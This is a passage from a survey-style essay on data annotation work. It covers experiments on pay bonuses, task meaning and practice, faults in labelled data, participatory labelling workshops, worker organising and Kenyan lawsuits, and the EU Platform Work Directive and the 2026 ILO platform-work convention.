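| Transcribe speakers with heavy accents | 400 | No significant effect | No |

The handwriting was easy, and people without a bonus already copied 95.2 per cent of the words correctly. The recordings were hard, and people got only 75.4 per cent of the words. That left plenty of room for improvement, but offering a dollar doesn't help a listener understand an accent they can't make out. Ho and colleagues conclude that bonuses work when effort improves the answer. They stress that this part of their evidence is a correlation across four tasks, not a causal test.

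The size and terms of the bonus mattered too. In the spelling task, a five-cent bonus had little or no effect, while each extra dollar offered was associated with 1.4 more mistakes found. People who had to find every mistake the others had found to earn the bonus did no better than people without one, perhaps because some of them gave up. The three Indian annotators whose companies wanted no errors at all were in a similar position.

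Paying everyone an extra dollar improved work on the spelling task as much as the quality bonus did, but it cost $1.50 a person instead of 97 cents because not everyone earned the bonus. Higher flat pay also improved the comparison of images, but less than the quality bonus did.

One result in the experiment supports clients who want to keep the power to reject work. Ho and colleagues promised some people payment if they found a single mistake. When there was no bonus, these people found 1.5 fewer mistakes than those given no such promise, so the fear of rejection seemed to make people more careful, though the promise may also have suggested that one mistake was enough. When the researchers also offered the quality bonus, the promise made no significant difference. A client could therefore guarantee payment and add a bonus for good work, probably without losing quality. This would cost the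 client more per task, but the freelancer would no longer risk losing both the fee and a good record because of one careless client.

These findings also bear on targets, though nobody in the experiment had one. In the spelling task, workers found 0.42 more mistakes for each extra minute they spent. If a client pushes a team from 50 tasks an hour to 60 or 70 on work of this kind, the labels would probably get worse, while on easy handwriting the same push might do no harm. Ho and colleagues suggest a cheap way to tell which kind a task is, by having a few people do it at a fixed price and comparing their times with their results. The Indian centres already timed a trial before each new type of task, and could have compared speed with accuracy in the same trial.

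John Horton, Daniel Chen and Aaron Shaw compared a wider range of incentives in *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*, fourteen by Ho and colleagues' count. According to Boing Boing's summary, *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011), two stood out, each adding almost half a correct answer to the control group's 2.08. One cut people's pay if they disagreed with others. The other, called "Bayesian Truth Serum", also takes account of how people expect others to answer. Ho and colleagues point out that the bonuses were only three cents on a 30-cent payment, which may be why most of them had little effect.

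It would be risky to conclude from this that annotators should be penalized for disagreeing with the majority. Such penalties can work when a question has a correct answer and most annotators find it. But when the question is whether a post is hateful, the penalties reward annotators for guessing what the majority will say, and Venezuelan annotators were already writing guides to help each other do that.

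How a client words an offer seems to matter less than what the client offers. In *Qualitative Framing of Financial Incentives* (2016), 1,135 Mechanical Turk workers labelled the emotions in tweets, and only the presentation of the incentive varied. This made no significant difference to quality on easy tweets, and it did not change how enjoyable or difficult workers found the task.

All these experiments changed the payment for one short task. An annotator who earns a living wage may stay longer, sleep better or stop working a second job at night. Any of these could affect the labels, but a nine-minute experiment can't detect such effects. The trial in Nairobi ran long enough, but Atkin and colleagues measured earnings, not labels.

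### Knowing what the labels are for

Chandler and Kapelner (2012), in *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, hired 2,471 people on Mechanical Turk, 1,318 in the United States and 1,153 in India, to mark the cells in medical images. The workers did not know they were in an experiment. Everyone had the same images, tool and pay. The pay was ten cents for the first image, nine for the second and so on down to two. Each image held 90 cells and took about five minutes.

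The researchers varied only what they told each group about the work. One group watched a video that thanked them and explained that medical researchers had more images than they could label and needed help to find tumour cells. A second group heard only about "objects of interest". A third heard the same and also learned that their work would be thrown away.

| | Told about tumour cells | Given no purpose | Told the work would be thrown away |
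|---|---|---|---|
| People | 845 | 798 | 828 |
| Finished at least one image | 80.6% | 76.2% | 72.3% |
| Finished five or more | 45.6% | 37.1% | 34.3% |
| Cells marked within two pixels of the centre | 67.6% | 65.1% | 61.4% |
| Average earnings per hour | $1.34 | $1.41 | $1.49 |

Among people who knew the purpose of the work, the share who finished five or more images was 8.5 percentage points higher than among people who were not told it, a rise of nearly a quarter. Their marks were slightly more accurate, but once Chandler and Kapelner allowed for country, the difference was less than a point and could easily have been chance. Among Americans alone it was 3.9 points, which is on the edge of statistical significance. People who knew their work would be thrown away did about as much as those who were not told a purpose, but were 7.2 points less accurate. The true gap may be larger, since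 more of this group left at the start, and those who left would probably have been the most careless.

Chandler and Kapelner's findings resemble those of an earlier laboratory experiment in which students assembled Lego under more and less meaningful conditions. They are harder to reconcile with the incentive study by Horton and his colleagues, who found no measurable effect from social and psychological appeals. The two studies may not conflict, because Horton and his colleagues counted correct answers, while Chandler and Kapelner found a clear gain only in the amount of work.

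This result is mixed for annotators. Telling people the purpose costs a client almost nothing, and 45 seconds in a training video would probably be enough. But it also led people to work for about 5 per cent less an hour, because more of them carried on after the price per image had fallen. Chandler and Kapelner say that employers might use meaning to get more work at a lower wage. The purpose does not have to be real. Their ten images were look-alikes edited in Photoshop, so the marks presumably helped no cancer researcher, yet one American wrote that it was a privilege to work on something so important.

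Finding the centre of a cell is the same job whether or not the cell is a tumour. In the Buenos Aires vehicle count, annotators who knew the purpose would also have known which label to choose, so an experiment on a task like that could well show a larger gain in quality.

### Practice

The participants in the wheelchair experiment became faster and more accurate within five minutes. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026) studied people over a longer period. Its 25 annotators were psychologists, communication experts, teachers, parents and adolescents, five of each. They worked on 1,021 dialogues, written by AI and corrected by people, in which somebody tries to influence a teenager. They identified which of 20 techniques, such as flattery, the speaker used, and described the speaker's intentions, the teenager's reaction and the possible consequences.

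Each annotator labelled 30 dialogues in the first week and about 175 others over the next two. In the fourth week they labelled the first 30 again from scratch. At the speeds they reached, this came to about 24 hours of work each.

| | First time | Second time |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per dialogue | 6.56 | 5.86 |
| Agreement between annotators (1 is perfect) | 0.319 | 0.327 |
| Agreement among psychologists and communication experts | 0.383 | 0.405 |
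| Agreement among teachers, parents and adolescents | 0.290 | 0.286 |
| Certainty about their own answers, out of 5 | 3.67 | 3.92 |
| Perceived workload (higher is heavier) | 50.8 | 60.6 |
| Score of a large model shown 30 labelled dialogues | 0.521 | 0.536 |
| Score of a small model trained on the labels | 0.268 | 0.275 |

The annotators were 11 per cent faster the second time, and felt more competent and more certain. The psychologists and communication experts wrote fuller answers, listing an average of 3.27 consequences per dialogue, up from 2.28. Overall agreement hardly changed. Annotators kept only about 65 per cent of their own earlier labels, and many of the changes went from a vague technique such as "liking" to a more specific one. They also found the work harder than before, which Markiewicz and colleagues take as a sign of learning, because people who know more notice more of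 their own mistakes. The work may also have felt harder because four weeks of reading about manipulation is tiring.

To see whether the labels had improved, the researchers used them to teach two language models, then scored how far the techniques the models identified in the other 871 dialogues overlapped with the labels. Labels from the second round gave slightly better scores. The gap was negligible when the large model was given three examples, and 0.015 when it was given 30. When the researchers counted a technique as present if two of the five annotators had chosen it, instead of three, the difference was indistinguishable from noise.

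Between the two rounds of this test, the same 25 people labelled the dialogues that served as the answer key. If they had settled into shared habits by the second week, their later labels would match the answer key better than their first ones even if the habits were bad. Nobody has independent correct answers for a task like this. The study also had no comparison group that waited four weeks without labelling anything, and some of the gain in speed must come from having read the 30 dialogues before. So the study is good evidence that annotators change with practice, and moderate evidence that their labels become more useful.

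Annotators do not always become more accurate with practice. Chandler and Kapelner's workers were 14 points less accurate once they had done more than ten images. By then they were earning two cents for about five minutes' work, and the people who carried on at that rate may have been the ones who rushed.

Short contracts may damage data, because a firm that keeps replacing its annotators has more of its work done by people who are still learning. This is an inference, as nobody in the study by Markiewicz and colleagues had a contract to lose and the study did not compare stable teams with changing ones. The loss depends on how long learning takes. If it takes four weeks, a team replaced every three months spends nearly a third of its time learning, and one that stays for 18 months spends about 5 per cent. The loss is smaller where a firm keeps renewing short contracts, as Sama often did.

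Clients could easily measure this by giving annotators some of their old tasks again, but they rarely do. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 papers on language technology reported checking whether annotators gave the same answers when they repeated a task. One of their interviewees had never heard of anyone doing this. Another thought it especially useful for tasks that require judgement, because people's understanding of a category changes as they work with it.

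### Faults that travel

The argument that excluding annotators harms the data usually starts from data cascades, in which early problems with data cause failures later. For example, if the instructions for labelling road images leave out people pushing bicycles, the accuracy rate can still be high, and the client may find out only when a test car fails to brake. By then the annotation team has moved on to another project. Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) named data cascades in *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"* and traced the failures to organisations undervaluing data work.

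Their finding that 92 per cent of practitioners had experienced a cascade measures how many people had seen one, not how many projects failed. If practitioners have worked on 25 projects each, and one project in ten suffers a cascade, about 93 per cent of them will have seen one. If they have worked on only two each, about 72 per cent of projects would have to suffer a cascade to produce a similar figure. The interviews show that cascades are a familiar experience and help explain how they happen. They cannot show how much better the data would have been if annotators had been able to speak up, which would require a comparison with similar projects where they could. People also remember failures better than projects that went smoothly, and a developer who blames the data may be overlooking a fault in the model.

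The problem persists in better-equipped companies. For *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, Gopinath, Bosch and Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners from nine organisations, most of them in the car industry, between April and June 2026. One engineer described lane markings that annotators had drawn in the wrong place in laser scans of the road. Automatic checks missed these errors, and there was far too much data for people to check. The engineer's team trained a model on the labels, ran it over the same data and re-examined the sequences where the model's output differed most from the labels.

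This is a clever way to find careless mistakes, but it does not find mistakes in the instructions, because a model trained on thousands of labels made under a bad rule will reproduce the rule. Gopinath and colleagues call the method circular for this reason. Two other practitioners said that separate teams handled the data sources, the models and the checks, and that nobody was responsible for the whole chain, so a defect could pass through several stages that each looked correct.

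Annotators might spot some of these defects, but not all. A manager who analysed crash data explained that the most violent crashes destroy the car's recording equipment. A set of 10,000 crashes can therefore lack the worst tenth, which by the manager's estimate accounts for 95 per cent of fatal accidents. Treating annotators better would not supply the missing recordings, although someone who had looked at thousands of crashes might ask why none was very bad.

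Gopinath and colleagues sort what practitioners told them into six themes, including traceability, copyright and the use of AI-generated data, but not annotators' pay, contracts or influence. The practitioners may have thought these unimportant or, like the clients in other studies, known little about them. In their survey, Denton and colleagues argue that low pay, unexplained rejections and the client's power all stand in the way of good work. They mention that many platform workers say poor communication makes their work worse. That is plausible, but one would expect people who have lost money over unclear instructions to say so. Denton and colleagues rely on other people's findings and do not test how these conditions affect labels.

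### Trials of prospects and influence

Horton and his colleagues tested fourteen incentives, including a promise of further jobs, which was not one of the two that stood out. The result is weak evidence about careers, because a promise of another small task on Mechanical Turk is very different from a promotion or a permanent contract.

Laux, Ho, Chandler and their colleagues all wrote the instructions in advance and did not let participants change them. Their designs could be adapted quite easily to test whether the data improve when annotators can influence the instructions. In the wheelchair experiment, one group could stop after 20 photographs, discuss the unclear cases and propose changes to the rules, while another group spent the same time rereading the rules. Wheelchair users would then have to judge the entrances, because marking the answers against the original rules would count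 any answer improved by the new rules as an error.

A trial of whether annotators' job prospects affect their labels would take longer and need the help of an annotation firm. The firm could offer half of its new annotators, chosen at random, a one-year contract instead of a three-month one, and compare the two groups' labels at the end. Many firms already record each annotator's speed and errors daily. The trial would also need a sample of labels that somebody had checked without relying on the client's instructions, and a client willing to pay for that check.

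## Attempts to give annotators a say, credit or a career

Several groups have tried to improve annotators' position without waiting for such trials. Researchers have let annotators rewrite the labelling categories, employers have tried paying more or training people on the job, workers have organised and gone to court, and lawmakers have written rules for platforms.

### Workshops that rewrote the categories

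The workshops in *Reimagining Data Work* went furthest in sharing decisions. Most of the organisers belong to a research network on feminicide, the killing of women because they are women. They wanted a dataset of news articles labelled for harmful reporting, such as blaming the victim, and for good reporting, such as treating a murder as part of a wider problem. A tool trained on it might one day warn journalists about problems in their drafts. Between December 2024 and October 2025, 79 people from 35 countries took part, all with experience of gender issues or journalism.

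The researchers drafted a list of categories from existing guidelines for journalists, but treated it as a starting point. In small online groups, participants each read and labelled one to three articles, then discussed the articles and the categories. They added a category for passive verbs that hide the killer, which are common in Spanish-language news. Their discussions also led the researchers to include photographs in the task. In later workshops, participants supplied articles from their own countries, and some led groups.

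The researchers first planned a single list for English, Spanish and Portuguese, but this failed. One English example of sensational language, "passionate outburst", became *crimen pasional* in Spanish, a phrase long used to excuse such murders. Participants also disagreed about whether an article should give the exact place of the crime. The researchers then held separate workshops in Spanish and English. The Spanish speakers, mostly Latin American, agreed on a list. The English speakers, who came from places as far apart as Nepal and Kenya, found it much harder.

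| Stage | People | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| First workshop, in three languages | 50 | None |
| Spanish workshop | 31 | $60, or $100 for leading a group |
| English workshop | 14 | $60, or $100 for leading a group |
| Labelling at home | 28 | $40, plus $50 to $150 for people who labelled more |

Participants discussed the categories, the choice of articles and whether to build an AI tool at all, but the researchers set their pay without consulting them because tight budgets left little to negotiate. The researchers announced the amounts for home labelling only after that stage had begun, and some payments arrived late. The paper's acknowledgements name all the participants, but none is an author. In a feedback survey, participants also asked for mentoring, training and public recognition, which the researchers were still considering.

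The 28 people who worked at home labelled an average of 15.5 articles each, or about 434 in all, at between $2.60 and $12.30 an article, depending on how many of them earned the higher payments. No commercial client would pay this for 100,000 articles. But paying 45 people $60 each to work out the categories in workshops costs $2,700 however many articles are labelled afterwards, which is $6.22 an article for 434 articles and under three cents for 100,000. A client could therefore hold the workshops first and have an annotation firm do the rest at its usual price, as long as the people who label the bulk of the data can still send back cases that the categories don't fit.

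Time is harder to save. The researchers estimate that a small team could have defined the task alone and outsourced it to a platform within a week, while their project took most of a year. Their participants were also unusually willing, shared their political aims and did not depend on the project for a living. An annotator on a three-month contract, with her team lead in the room, would have more reason to guess what the client wants, as the petrol-station team in Buenos Aires did.

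The researchers did not test whether the labels were better than ordinary ones. The best sign that they might be is a group leader's recollection that participants found six problems in an article the team had already labelled as a demonstration.

### DataWorks and Karya

DataWorks is a research project at the Georgia Institute of Technology in Atlanta that hires adults from groups under-represented in computing and pays them while they learn to clean and label data for outside organisations. *When Workers Want to Say No* (2024), by DataWorks researchers including Rothschild, who led the interviews with clients on Mechanical Turk, examines what happens when employees understand a project well enough to question it or want to turn it down. Most annotators in the earlier sections could refuse a task only by giving up the pay for it.

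This is good evidence that entry-level data workers can take part in such decisions when their employer wants them to, but weak evidence about careers. DataWorks employs only a few people at a time, so even a full list of their later jobs would not show what they would have earned without DataWorks. Answering that question for Sama took more than a thousand applicants and a control group in the Nairobi trial.

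Karya is much larger and emphasizes pay. It grew out of Microsoft's research lab in India and sends tasks to people's phones, such as reading sentences aloud in Kannada, a language of southern India. In 2023 it told *Time* magazine that it paid at least $5 an hour, more than four times the starting wage at Infolks in Kerala. It also promised workers a share of the proceeds whenever it resold their data, a form of credit that no other employer in this survey offered.

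By Karya's own figures, it had paid about $800,000 to some 30,000 people by then, an average of $27 each, or a little over five hours' work at the minimum rate. Karya also capped each person's total earnings at $1,500, roughly the average yearly income in India, to leave work for others. Even someone who reached the cap would have had only about 300 hours of work at that rate. Karya presents the work as extra income, not as a career, and a few well-paid hours can be very welcome to a farming family. But a high hourly rate is a poor guide to workers' total income.

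### Workers as researchers

In the Data Workers' Inquiry, data workers study their own workplaces. Milagros Miceli, who led the research in Buenos Aires and Sofia, started the project with colleagues in 2024. The first 15 workers, from countries including Kenya, Venezuela and Germany, chose their own questions and published the results as essays, films and podcasts. Unlike the feminicide workshops, the project gives workers authorship. It has no power over any employer, so its effect depends on whether journalists, unions and lawmakers use the results.

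The African Content Moderators Union took a similar approach to its map of the African industry. Pidoux and colleagues describe the union's seven-month partnership with a Swiss data-rights organisation, which began in August 2024. The partners agreed on how to divide the grant and met every week. Union members gathered what they knew about each company, helped to write the questionnaire and gave interviews to journalists when the map came out. Five of them are co-authors of the paper. They say they object to the conditions of data work, not to the work itself, and want recognition of the skills it takes.

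All five have left the companies they worked for and regard the way their contracts ended as retaliation. James Oyange, who moderated TikTok videos, lost his job while he was campaigning. Kauna Malgwi and Sonia Kgomo lost theirs shortly before their contracts expired, when their project moved from Sama to another supplier, Majorel. The transfer would have ended other people's jobs too, so the timing alone does not show that anyone singled them out. Organising at a supplier is difficult because the client can move the work to a competitor in the same city, as happened here.

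### Unions and lawsuits

Annotators in Kenya also have their own organisation, the Data Labelers Association. Neither the association nor the moderators' union has a collective agreement with a major supplier.

The Kenyan court cases have gone further against the client, Meta, than anything the unions have achieved in the workplace. Former moderators sued both Meta and Sama, and Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it because it did not employ them. In September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal let the cases against Meta go ahead, without deciding whether Meta owed the moderators anything. Sama has since gone into liquidation, so even if the moderators win, they may have to join its other creditors, which makes Meta's liability more important.

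Such cases can take many years. In the 1990s, tens of thousands of volunteers ran chatrooms for the internet company AOL without pay. They later brought a class action, which was settled for $15 million in 2011. An annotator who stays in the trade for 18 months would leave long before a case like that ended.

Google's raters, the writers at Accenture and Alamo's staff in Buenos Aires have won more by organising, but their gains concern pay and working conditions. Unions could also bargain over instructions, for example by asking for paid time to discuss unclear cases, but the agreements described so far do not include this.

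### The European directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, requires member states to pass their own laws to protect people who work through platforms. It covers online work as well as delivery and taxi driving, but only work done inside the EU. It therefore covers a freelancer in Spain who draws bounding boxes for an American platform, but not one in Kenya who draws them for a German carmaker.

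Under the best-known rule of the EU Platform Work Directive, if the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law presumes that the person is an employee, and the platform has to prove otherwise. Reclassified workers gain employees' rights under national law, such as a minimum wage and paid leave. For a microtask worker with 45 minutes of paid work a day, the value of these rights depends heavily on whether unpaid time spent searching for tasks counts as working time.

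Freelancers who stay freelance also gain rights, mainly over software:

- Only a human being may decide to suspend or close an account.
- If a platform uses an automated system to refuse payment, it has to give written reasons and answer a request for review within two weeks.
- Platforms may not process data from private conversations, and must provide a channel where workers can talk to each other without being monitored.
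- Workers can take their ratings and reviews with them when they leave.

The right to move ratings addresses European microtask workers' complaint that they start from zero on each new platform. It is also the closest the Directive comes to helping with careers, although no platform has to give weight to a competitor's ratings. The rule on refused payment covers only decisions that software makes or supports, so it may not apply when a client reads the work and unfairly rejects it by hand.

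A platform must also consult its employees' representatives before it introduces automated systems or changes them substantially. If the platform has more than 250 workers in a country, it pays for an expert to advise the representatives. Staff could therefore question a program that times each task, but they gain no right to question the task instructions.

When a supplier hires the worker on a platform's behalf, the worker must get the same protection as someone the platform hires directly. Office staff at an annotation firm may also be covered, since a firm that delivers labels over the internet and monitors its staff with software might fit the definition of a platform, but courts would have to decide. The client at the top of the supply chain has no duties unless it runs the platform itself, as Microsoft does with UHRS.

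One provision will require platforms to tell authorities and workers' representatives how many people work through them in each country, which intermediaries they use and, on request, the average hours and income of regular workers. This could help researchers more than annotators. Nobody has a head count of annotators, and these figures would be a start on one, though they would not reveal the platforms' clients.

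Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the 2 December 2026 deadline to implement the Directive, according to Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* ("Only four countries met the deadline"). Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had carried out parts of the Directive. The day before the deadline, eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft, as Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) report in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*. Simet and Bacciarelli, who campaign for stronger protection, want the European Commission to take late governments to court. Unions fear that some countries will use the new laws to weaken existing protection, according to Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries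 met the deadline to implement law*.

Regulators can enforce strict rules on automated management. In August 2026 Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for dismissing drivers through automated systems. But the Directive does not protect the many annotators who work for European clients and live outside Europe.

### The ILO convention

On 12 June 2026, government, employer and worker delegates to the International Labour Organization adopted a treaty, the *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026), by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. It explicitly covers online work and the self-employed, and Human Rights Watch's *ILO adopts landmark treaty on gig work* (2026) counts data labelling among the work the treaty covers. A non-binding recommendation with more detailed guidance was supposed to accompany it, but negotiators ran out of time.

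The treaty binds only countries that ratify it and takes effect a year after the second ratification, so it cannot be in force anywhere before June 2027. The American government voted against it. The governments of Bangladesh and Argentina abstained, as did India's, according to the National Law Review. The studies above include annotators in all four countries. Governments that abstained can still ratify the treaty, but their abstentions are not encouraging.

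Freelancers benefit from most of the treaty's rules, including those on safety, harassment, unlawful account closures and explanations of automated decisions. The main exception is pay. Employees must get at least the minimum wage, but governments need only "give consideration" to extending it to freelancers. Labour Review's *The ILO Convention on Platform Labour* calls this a significant loss because it leaves freelance crowdworkers open to very low piece rates. The pay clause is probably the most important one for most of the microtask workers in this survey.

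Lawyers and activists disagree about the convention's rule on employment status. Governments must classify workers "guided mainly by the facts" of how they work and are paid, "among other elements". According to *Labour Review*, employers won that last phrase, and platforms will use it to deny that anyone is an employee. De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, argues that the phrase leaves room for a presumption of employment like the European one, and that a contract calling someone self-employed cannot override the facts. He is a labour lawyer who advised the workers' side in the negotiations, so he has a reason to prefer this more generous reading, but the text does allow it. National courts will probably decide the matter.

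The treaty also covers subcontracting chains. It requires governments to divide responsibility between the platform and any intermediary, which would help a Kenyan worker on Remotasks who did not know that Scale AI owned it. Like the Directive, it gives the client no duties of its own.

| | EU directive | ILO convention |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Work done in the EU | Countries that ratify it |
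| Freelancers | Rights over software and data; employee rights if reclassified | Most rights, but no guaranteed minimum wage |
| Staff a supplier hires for a platform | Same protection as the platform's own workers | Governments divide responsibility |
| Office staff of an annotation firm | Only if the firm counts as a platform | Only if the firm counts as a platform or intermediary |
| Client at the top | No duties unless it runs the platform | No duties unless it runs the platform |
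| Say over labels and instructions | None | None |
| Careers | Ratings can move with the worker | Governments must encourage skills and careers |
| Position in December 2026 | Four of 27 countries on time | Not yet in force |

The treaty's clause on careers calls for governments to take measures that "encourage career and skills development", according to national circumstances. A country could probably satisfy it with a few training courses, or presumably with certificates like China's. But in the Nairobi trial, training without a job did not clearly raise earnings.

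### Cost, secrecy and relocation

Clients and suppliers have reasons to resist giving annotators more influence, most obviously cost. But some forms of influence cost little. If ten annotators earn $2 an hour and each spend half an hour a week discussing unclear cases, the discussions cost $10 a week in wages. Saving the team from redoing one day's work would save $160 in wages, enough to pay for 16 weeks of discussions. Higher pay and longer contracts cost much more, and a supplier that offers them may lose the order to a competitor that does not.

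Confidentiality is a good reason not to publish a client's plans, but a weaker reason not to consult annotators, who have already seen the data and the instructions and have usually signed a confidentiality agreement. The ILO treaty requires governments to protect platforms' commercially sensitive information, and the European directive allows courts to order platforms to hand over confidential evidence while keeping it protected. Neither prevents a supplier from telling its team that a vehicle count is for planning parking bays. Alamo's forged identity documents are a harder case, because the purpose itself was the client's idea and the annotators were handing over their own papers.

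The risk that work will move abroad is more serious. French companies already buy annotation in Madagascar, and a European law that makes freelancers in France more expensive would give them another reason to do so. Some work is harder to move, such as recording a regional accent or judging whether a legal answer is right under Italian law. A treaty could limit the problem if most countries that supply annotators ratified it, but the first few to ratify would risk losing work to the rest.

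AI systems that label data also weaken annotators' bargaining position. If software can do the work, a strike or a request for higher pay gives the client a reason to switch sooner, and the raters at GlobalLogic may already have been training a system to replace them. But software tends to take the easy cases first, leaving people with ambiguous ones such as the film that could be a video game and the SUV that may or may not be a car. Instructions are most likely to fall short in these cases, and an annotator's objection is most useful there. A client could therefore lose more by ignoring the few annotators who remain than it would have by ignoring the larger workforce it started with.

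That argument helps the ten who stay. The others would need a career that leads out of annotation, and neither the European directive nor the ILO treaty obliges anyone to pay for their retraining. The right to carry a rating from one platform to another is of little use to someone rated for drawing boxes around cars if no platform still pays for that work.
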